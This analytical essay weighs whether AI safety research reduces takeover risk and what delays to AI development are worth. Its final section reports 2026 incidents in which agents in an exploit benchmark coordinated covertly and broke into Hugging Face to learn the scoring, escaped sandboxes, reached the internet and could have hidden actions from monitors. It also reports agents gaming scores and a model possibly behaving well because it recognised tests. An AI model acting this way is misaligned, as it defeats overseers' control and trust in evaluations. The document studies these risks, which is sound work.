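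In theory, safety work could also prolong a race that danger would have ended. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI, and *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on it. The models suggest an enforced legal limit on capability as a remedy. It would act like the limit of 3 in the table, and safety work done under it would lower the risk.

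### Fewer warning signs

Safety work may also reduce the motivation to do more of it. Warning signs, meaning visible failures or test results that make people more concerned about AI risk, lead companies to spend more on safety and governments to regulate. That leads to fewer failures, so people worry less and put less effort into safety until failures become more common again.

Safety work can be offset much as a thermostat offsets an extra heater, by turning down the central heating so that the room's temperature hardly changes. Suppose companies and governments tolerate about two alarming AI incidents a year, and a charity pays for a method that prevents one of them. Attention then moves elsewhere, companies cut their safety budgets, and eventually there are two incidents a year again. The charity's work can be offset in this way even if no company would have developed the method itself.

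People adjust their safety efforts only to the danger they can see. A model that behaves well while hiding its aims produces no warning signs, so the level of safety that seems adequate may be far too low. This adjustment can also be slow and uneven. Problems may build up unnoticed and then appear all at once, and governments may do too little or too much in response.

A stronger version of the argument applies if AI systems will probably still be unsafe when they become able to take over. One of the better hopes is then a severe but containable incident that frightens governments into a treaty. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an incident, and that it would halve the 30% takeover risk in the running example. The chance of an incident then lowers takeover risk by 3 percentage points. A safety method that makes current models behave better, and so halves that chance, raises takeover risk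 by 1.5 points. The method does harm overall unless it lowers the risk by at least 1.5 points in other ways.

But preventing small incidents doesn't always make a large one that serves as a warning less likely, because a small incident might have led companies to fix the fault that would later have caused the large one. Frightening events also don't always produce good policy. The argument doesn't apply to all safety work either. A test that exposes a model's hidden aims creates a warning sign, and research on how to verify a treaty or align much stronger systems barely changes how today's models behave.

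Governments also need useful measures to take when a warning sign alarms them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that what people decide in a crisis depends on the ideas already available, so researchers should have simple and well-tested methods ready. If researchers neglected safety so that warning signs would appear, a government might respond to one by requiring safeguards that don't exist yet.

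### The climber who is sure to fall

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give a philosophical argument for a similar conclusion that doesn't rely on public concern. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

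Safety work might do the same for AI by preventing small failures and letting systems grow more powerful before the first serious one. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. One possible definition of a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
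3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. If an action is expected to make things worse, one should not do it.

The second and third premises concern expectations, so they allow for luck, such as the climber landing on a pillow or on spikes. These premises also explain why the argument doesn't apply to most safety measures. For instance, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

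Cappelen and colleagues examine three responses. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. To see how much safety would have to improve, suppose safety work delays the first failure until it would be ten times as bad. If failure is still certain, the expected harm is ten times as high. If safety work lowers the chance of failure to 60%, the expected harm is still six times as high, and it falls below the original level only if that chance drops below 10%.

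The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up. First, every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people and institutions, which limits its reliability. Second, near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires only power. Third, if people use AI for protection, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and once AI is powerful enough, even a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

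Another response is to reduce the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, but they expect it to face the same three problems. Reducing the damage might also make the timing of failures more variable. If the damage grows steeply with time, making some failures happen later adds more harm than making others happen earlier prevents.

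The remaining responses concern what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist will certainly destroy a town of 30,000 people and a city of 400,000, but a village of 2,000 can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack worse, because it hits the town instead, but saving it is obviously right. If an AI catastrophe is coming anyway, safety work that saves people in the meantime seems right for the same reason. The paper replies that nobody can be sure of such a catastrophe, and that safety work could bring it forward by making AI look safe and attracting more investment. Other responses are that people will learn from a serious failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh its harms. The paper considers both doubtful, partly because lessons may spread more slowly than AI improves.

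The comparison with the climber is weak here because an injured climber stops climbing, while AI developers may carry on after a small failure. If they do, letting the failure happen only adds a small disaster to the large one that follows. So an early failure does good only if it stops or slows development, or makes it much safer. Cappelen and colleagues say that if the reasoning is right about one climb, it applies to every climb. But that is true only if every failure sends AI back to a low level of power, and when a company repairs its model, the model keeps the power it already had.

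The argument is still a fair warning to anyone who thinks failure is nearly certain. It has much less force for someone who gives humanity a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, as in the running example, because safety work can then prevent the catastrophe instead of just delaying it. The argument also assumes that failures do more damage as AI becomes more powerful, but once a failure could kill everyone, more power may not make it much worse.

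### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety work directly helps people build more powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. For example, a researcher might find a way to improve a safety score that also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. If other developers adopt it for that reason, dangerous systems arrive sooner. In the simple model from the start of this report, the result adds to S(T), but S(T) also loses the research the field would have done in the lost time.

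Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 70 on general ability. One method raises the safety score to 70 and leaves ability unchanged, while another raises both scores by 10 points. Someone who looks only at the safety test can't tell the two methods apart. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both scores and show that safety improved by more than it would have through ordinary progress. Cautious researchers would choose methods that hardly affect general ability.

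They illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Image classifiers generally get better at this as they get more accurate, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. But if that trend held, even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach only about 88% on the usual detection score. Some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate, so their contribution to safety is clearer.

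In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. Across many models, scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose together with scores on tests of ability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. These benchmarks can still be useful, since smarter models may really make fewer mistakes of some kinds, but a strong correlation suggests that this part of safety will improve without help from safety researchers.

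One objection is that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so researchers need to build such models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other problems need work, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better models. A small academic group can accept this more easily than a company that says it must keep up with its rivals to influence them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that such a company probably couldn't reliably hold a large lead, and that spending more on safety might reduce the risk further anyway.

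The test also misses some effects. A method can leave ability scores unchanged and still make a product easier to sell, because customers want reliable models. The revenue then helps fund the next, more powerful model. This effect is probably small compared with that of capability research. Counting every such effect as a reason to stop would rule out almost all safety work.

### The dispute over human feedback

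The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Safety researchers developed much of this method to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. It also turned language models that continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 started a commercial race.

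Critics say that safety researchers helped to cause that race. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika had pointed out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences over general tasks can amount to making it smarter. They suggested teaching models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that preference training, by making models more reliable, may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

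Paul Christiano, who led early work on the method at OpenAI, defended it in January 2023. He argued that it was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that as it became more valuable, somebody else became more likely to develop it. He thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more sudden once they found out. He also saw it as a necessary step towards supervising systems whose work is hard for people to judge. He did not think all research on the method was good for safety.

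Almost four years later, his commercial argument is harder to assess than it looks. ChatGPT showed that there was a huge market for a helpful assistant, but nobody can rerun 2022 to see whether an assistant trained only by imitation would have done as well. A modest difference in quality could have changed the public's reaction a great deal or hardly at all.

The argument that others would have developed the method anyway reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to the early research. If they would have done so a year later, the research brought the race forward by at most about a year and gave safety researchers at most a year's head start on whatever the method made possible. Whether it helped on balance depends on what safety researchers did with that year, and on whether the public attention ChatGPT attracted did more for safety than the investment it attracted did for capability.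 The method probably sped up commercial AI somewhat, but it is much less clear whether it raised takeover risk.

### Doubts about the sign of the total effect

Because people can react to safety work in so many ways, some doubt that anyone can know whether it helps on balance. Luc Brinkman and his co-authors write in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) that Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI safety for many years, sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse.

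That figure is their paraphrase of an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the passage they quote, Karnofsky says of the odds that an action does good, "I tend to think it's worse than 51⁄49", and expects them to approach an even chance as one learns about more considerations. He does not give a 49% estimate of his own impact. He also calls AI safety a great cause and says he is excited to work in it, so he seems to think the work is worth doing even though the odds are barely better than even.

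Brinkman and his co-authors also write that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons. They cite no statement by Clifton, so this is weak evidence about what he thinks.

They attribute the difficulty to what they call hidden failure. A company selling a useless product soon notices that nobody buys it, but a safety project can have users, citations and funding without lowering the risk, because it may address the wrong problem or offer a solution that doesn't work. It could even raise the risk while everyone involved considers it a success.

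Such doubt sharply reduces the expected benefit in the running example. Suppose a researcher's five years of work will change the chance of a takeover by 1 in 28,000, but she doesn't know in which direction. If the odds that she is helping are 51 to 49, the expected benefit is 2% of that size, or about 1 in 1.4 million. With eight billion people alive, that is still around 5,700 lives in expectation, but the expected benefit is zero if the odds are really 50 to 50. Karnofsky thought odds of 60 to 40 were more reasonable for people with narrower aims. At those odds, the expected benefit would be a fifth of the full effect, or about 1 in 140,000, though a narrower project would usually have a smaller effect to begin with.

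## Buying time: what an extra month is worth

A delay has one clear advantage over an ordinary research project: everyone who works on AI safety gets the extra time. In a 2022 forum post, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should therefore work on delaying dangerous AI instead of on alignment itself. A few months earlier, they had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the hardest parts of alignment. They gave several reasons for changing their minds:

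- Delaying dangerous systems by a year gives the whole field another year to solve the problem.
- Late time, meaning time gained just before those systems arrive, is worth more than time gained by a general slowing now. By then the field will have more people and more knowledge, and it can study systems close to the dangerous ones.
- Some research steps can't start until earlier ones finish, so hiring more people doesn't always make up for a lack of time.
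- A few exceptional people may do most of the valuable alignment research. An ordinary researcher might help more by buying time for them than by doing research herself.

Some of the work they proposed was technical. A test that exposed misaligned behaviour might lead a company to hold back a model and warn its competitors. A paper that demonstrated a theoretical worry in a real system might persuade researchers at AI companies that alignment is difficult. They also wanted more meetings between companies, and agreements to publish less about new techniques. They expected companies to slow down if their leaders were worried about catastrophe and had something concrete to do about it.

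Larsen and colleagues recommended that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from the roughly 20% they thought were already doing so. They assumed that AI with general human-level ability was 5 to 15 years away, that alignment was hard and current approaches would probably fail, and that the field was far behind where it needed to be. Someone who expects ordinary safety work to be enough has much less reason to follow their advice.

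### When a delay beats a career

A commenter on the post turned the first reason into a simple condition. An average researcher should work on delay if

months gained × number of researchers > months she could work herself

In the running example, 1,000 researchers have five years left. A researcher who spends all 60 months on her own research contributes 60 researcher-months. The whole field does that much in 0.06 months, so a delay of 1.8 days would add as much research as her five years of work.

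A full month would give the field another 83 researcher-years:

5 × log₂(10,083 / 10,000) ≈ 0.06 percentage points

That is about 1 chance in 1,700 of preventing a takeover, or as much as nearly 17 researchers achieve in five years each.

If talent is very uneven, an ordinary researcher needs to gain less time to break even. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are each worth 100 ordinary researchers. An ordinary researcher then breaks even with a delay of 0.9 days, while one of the top ten would have to gain three months. This is why they wanted people with promising ideas to stay in research. But they also admitted that among the best tenth of junior researchers, it is extremely hard to tell who will turn out to be exceptional, and moving one of those people out of research by mistake would lose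 a lot of valuable work.

The condition is for one person's choice, and it gets harder to meet when many people switch to buying time. Larsen and colleagues thought that 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem and wanted to reduce this to 50%. In a field of 1,000, that is a drop from 800 people to 500. The 800 would do 4,000 researcher-years of work in five years, and the 500 would need eight years to do the same. So the 300 who switched would have to gain three years between them, or 3.7 days each, which is twice the original threshold. If they were the least productive 300 and had contributed only a tenth of the field's results, a delay of less than seven months would be enough.

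### One person against 30,000

A sceptic in the same debate argued that gaining 1.8 days is harder than it may sound, because so many people are working to make AI more capable. He guessed that there were 30,000 of them. If progress is proportional to their number, removing one for five years delays dangerous systems by 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half. That is a thirtieth of what the same five years would achieve as safety research. The true figure is probably lower, because the company would hire someone else.

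Persuading that person to move into safety research is much better, but hardly any of the benefit comes from the delay. The field gains a researcher whose five years of work are worth 1.8 days of everyone's time, and the slowdown adds only an hour and a half.

In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. That is 45 to 150 times as much as the sceptic calculated. They said they were still revising the estimate. The two figures probably differ mostly because each side had a different kind of action in mind, as the sceptic was thinking of slowing AI down one worker at a time.

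To do more good by buying time than by doing research, one person has to influence a decision that binds many others. Suppose she spends five years building a test for dangerous behaviour, and there is a 1% chance that the test leads all the leading companies to wait six months. The expected delay is 1.8 days, which is worth about as much as five years of her research. A team of ten would need a 10% chance to match the value of their research. Laws, agreements between companies, and advice to someone who decides what thousands of engineers work on can have the same kind of effect.

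Developers could also buy time by keeping a technique secret. Larsen and colleagues mention PaLM, a Google language model whose developers reported a 15% training speed-up from running parts of the model in parallel. If Google hadn't published this, its competitors would have had to find it for themselves. But training 15% faster shortens the time until dangerous systems arrive by far less than 15%, and a competitor may soon find the same technique.

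Nobody has measured the probabilities in these examples, and the case for buying time depends on them much more than on the size of the field. A project with a 1% chance of stopping a whole industry for six months is nearly a long shot itself.

### Late time and research in sequence

Suppose a research plan needs six experiments of three months each, and researchers can't design one until they have seen the results of the previous one. The plan takes 18 months whether 10 or 1,000 people work on it. If dangerous systems are due in 15 months, a three-month delay would let the plan finish in time, but doubling the number of researchers wouldn't.

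Most problems have some steps like this and some that people can share out:

time needed = time for steps in sequence + (work that can be shared ÷ number of researchers)

If alignment requires two years of steps that must be done one after another, plus 4,000 researcher-years of other work, 1,000 people would need six years and 2,000 would need four. No number of people could finish in less than two. The running example ignores these sequential steps, so it understates the value of delay if they are what holds alignment back. Larsen and colleagues say only that some people believe they are.

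Their larger claim is that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. A general slowdown in 2022 would have added little of this more valuable time, whereas a pause once powerful assistants existed would add only time of this kind.

In the running example, suppose AI makes every researcher five times as productive in the final year. Total effort by the end is 14,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000, and an extra month adds 417. This lowers the risk by 0.21 points, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary month. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, the extra month lowers the risk by 0.31 points. So an extra month at the end is worth roughly 3.5 to 5 ordinary ones. Its value rises by less than the speed-up because the AI assistants have already done a lot of work before the delay begins.

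Time may also be harder to buy later. By then, a company loses more by pausing for a month, and its engineers have the same AI assistants as alignment researchers. Larsen and colleagues accept that their argument requires either assistants that help alignment more than capability, or a way to stop capability work while alignment work continues.

If late time is worth so much, the value of research done now depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two possibilities. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI does more, and only the total counts. If people contribute 10 units and AI 90, then 10% more human work raises the total by 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, so the result depends on how well they understand the problem. If they understand it 10% better,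 the total rises by 10%, so later AI work multiplies the value of what researchers learn now.

One reply was that the main limit will be how powerful an AI people dare to use, so researchers should work on oversight, which would also help with every other problem. The comparison's author doubted that anyone could tell how much oversight lowers the risk without more basic research. Another commenter got useful answers from language models only on questions he could almost answer himself, because only then could he spot the wrong ones. This fits the multiplicative model and means that people who want to use late time well can't simply wait for it.

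### How much research AI can do

A simple formula shows what a speed-up of 5 to 10 times requires:

speed-up = 1 / (share people still do + share AI does ÷ AI's relative speed)

If AI does half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast. AI has to do at least 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up, and at least 90% for a tenfold speed-up. This assumes that people don't change what they work on, although they would probably choose more projects that suit AI.

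Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of which work AI can take over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the more encouraging one in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattering the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small language model.

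Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any model that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results, but they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

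The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

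The comparison was unequal because the agents could improve their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method.

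In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This is closer to the situation that matters, where an AI has to align a stronger successor. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

All of this depends on having a good test. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the agents could help with faults that nobody has a test for, and whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks. They also warn that harder faults may show up only when a model works for days at a time. Each attempt would then take much longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might fall behind capability, where progress is easier to measure, and that would undermine the argument for late time.

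*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one on the characters that language models can adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

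Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, but their judgment was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

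A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, and it is also unclear how much of alignment does.

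AI assistance could even make extra time late in AI development harmful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that because alignment includes many vague tasks that are hard to check, AI systems may produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody notices, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. A company that spent a six-month pause on such research could end up with false confidence, as it could after a misleading safety test.

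A speed-up of 5 to 10 times therefore seems plausible for work on faults that researchers can measure easily. The evidence from mid-2026 doesn't support a speed-up that large for alignment research as a whole. If open-ended thinking takes up half of a researcher's time and AI can't do it, AI can at most double the researcher's overall speed.

### Rivals, stored-up computing power and bad outreach

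Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that slowing careful companies could let a less careful one get ahead. If the leading company pauses for six months while a less careful rival two months behind carries on, the pause delays dangerous systems by only two months, and the rival builds them first.

Larsen and colleagues replied with a guess, made in 2022, that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others probably had more than six months' lead over less careful developers. They said this depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive. They preferred measures that slow everyone, such as less publishing across the field or outside audits that new companies would also feel pressure to accept. They also thought most of the risk came from having no solution to alignment. If nobody can align the system, it matters less who builds it, so they were willing to give up some of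 the careful companies' lead for a better chance of finding a solution.

A pause can also end with a jump to much more powerful models if chips and algorithms keep improving while developers aren't training larger ones. Suppose that each year these improvements quadruple the computing power a given budget buys. After a two-year pause, a company could go straight to using sixteen times as much computing power on the same budget. The pause would have gained much less than two years, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the models in between. Supporters of delay can reply that companies would buy fewer chips during a long pause, or that a pause could cover chips too. The problem is smaller for a short pause at the end, because chips and algorithms have less time to improve.

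Clumsy outreach might bring dangerous AI closer. In a widely supported comment on the post, Oliver Habryka wrote that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to take part in building it. He expected general concern about safety to turn into a fight over who controls the technology. He also worried that people seeking political influence would exaggerate or lie, and that a community organised around persuasion would lose its ability to think clearly. He still considered buying time one of the best uses of his own time, but he objected to sending thousands of people to do it.

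Larsen and colleagues agreed that poor outreach is risky. They wanted the people who talk to AI companies to have good judgment and know the technical arguments well, whereas they said writing a sound technical paper takes only technical skill. People with both qualities may be rare. One alignment researcher at an AI company asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and he thought only two of their arguments had no clear flaws.

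If a campaign could backfire, it has to produce a much longer delay when it succeeds to be worth the effort. Suppose it has a 60% chance of delaying dangerous systems by nine days and a 40% chance of bringing them forward by nine days. The average delay is 1.8 days, which would be barely enough to justify one person spending five years on it.

### What delay costs people alive now

If superintelligent AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, some people would die waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates the harm from waiting, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

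He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

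(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

In the more useful version of the model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the waiting time that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

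| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. The longest waits make sense when research moves at a moderate pace or when the starting risk is very high.

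Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research change over time. He assumes that it is moderate until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, very fast for some weeks or months afterwards because researchers can study the system itself, and slower again after a year or so. Under these assumptions, the best plan in many cases is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before putting it to wide use. He agrees with Larsen and colleagues that extra time is worth more late in development, but his model often favours moving faster before then.

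The basic model implies a rule that is easy to apply. Another year's wait is worthwhile if

yearly fall in risk > yearly death rate × chance of a successful launch

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, the model's death rate is 2.5% a year. With the running example's 70% chance of success, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.75 percentage points. If a takeover would kill everyone, an ordinary extra year falls short because it lowers the risk by only 0.7 points. A late year, when researchers are 5 to 10 times as productive, lowers it by 2.2 to 3.1 points, which is enough.

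But the model overstates the harm of short delays because it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are young enough to survive one. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, only a third of the rate in his model. At the real death rate, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile, and even an ordinary year meets that threshold.

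An early launch benefits people who are old, ill or poor more than those who are young and comfortable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration even though it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated view. The paper makes no policy recommendation, but it warns that a badly run pause could push AI work into secret or military projects, and that a premature one might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

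Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term survival would weigh delay against other existential threats instead of against ordinary deaths. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about 1 point. If so, delay reduces total risk unless the other threats add more than 1 point a year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year. New technologies such as engineered viruses are a greater worry, and an aligned superintelligence might protect people from them. But even if all these threats added up to a 10% risk over a century, a year's delay would add only about 0.1 points, well below the 0.7 points it removes in the running example.

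## How research has slowed AI development, and for how long

The case for buying time depends on the chance that a few people's work can delay a whole industry. There was little evidence about how large that chance is until 2026, when the leading AI companies stopped or postponed parts of their work several times, for reasons ranging from a failed test to a break-in by their own models.

### How a result becomes a delay

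Research delays AI development most directly when a test leads a company to hold back a new model. This protects the public from that model. Holding back the model delays systems capable of takeover only if it also slows work on the next one, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor.

A demonstration, such as one of a real system deceiving its trainers, works by changing what executives and legislators believe. This effect is the hardest to trace because they have usually seen a lot of other evidence by the time they act, which may be years later.

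Under a safety standard, a company commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place before it continues with any model that reaches a given level of ability. A test then only has to show that the model has reached that level. Safety research can cause this kind of delay, but it can also shorten it, since the company resumes work once the safeguards are good enough.

Verification helps when rivals would all prefer to slow down but don't trust each other. If neither of two companies can tell whether the other has stopped training, each has a reason to carry on, and a reliable way of checking removes that reason. Research on verification achieves nothing until somebody wants an agreement, but an agreement may be impossible without it.

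### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately on their assigned tasks, but some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

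METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi adds that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

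The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the same behaviour in more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the entire internet. He also noted that other companies, including his own, had had similar but less serious incidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, and Google and Meta later reported break-ins by their own models.

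### OpenAI's summer and autumn pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then checked the rest of the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

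OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack and early evidence about a new model, Astra. Under OpenAI's safety standard, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet this definition.

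The tests that settled the question show research affecting a decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws but might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took over the computer the browser was running on. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

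OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, though some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. By then it had put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet and extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they are expected to pause the work.

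This monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and it continues to do so after a pause ends. If that computing power would otherwise have gone into making models more capable, the monitoring also slows development a little, although OpenAI has not estimated by how much.

In September, despite the stronger barriers, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September.

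During those 11 days, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another and reached the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses the agents had found and then restarted training.

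Outsiders had little chance to judge whether that was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

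### The release that tests stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns.

The result is surprising because OpenAI had praised the previous version, Astra, for staying within limits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had taken the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, but a few weeks later Astra's successor was too unreliable to release.

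Perhaps the further training that produced GPT-6.1 undid part of the improvement, or Astra behaved well in the earlier tests because it recognised them as tests. Either would be a reason to test each version again instead of relying on the last one's results. Shelving the release kept an unreliable model from the public, but there is no sign that OpenAI stopped working on the model's successors while the release was on hold.

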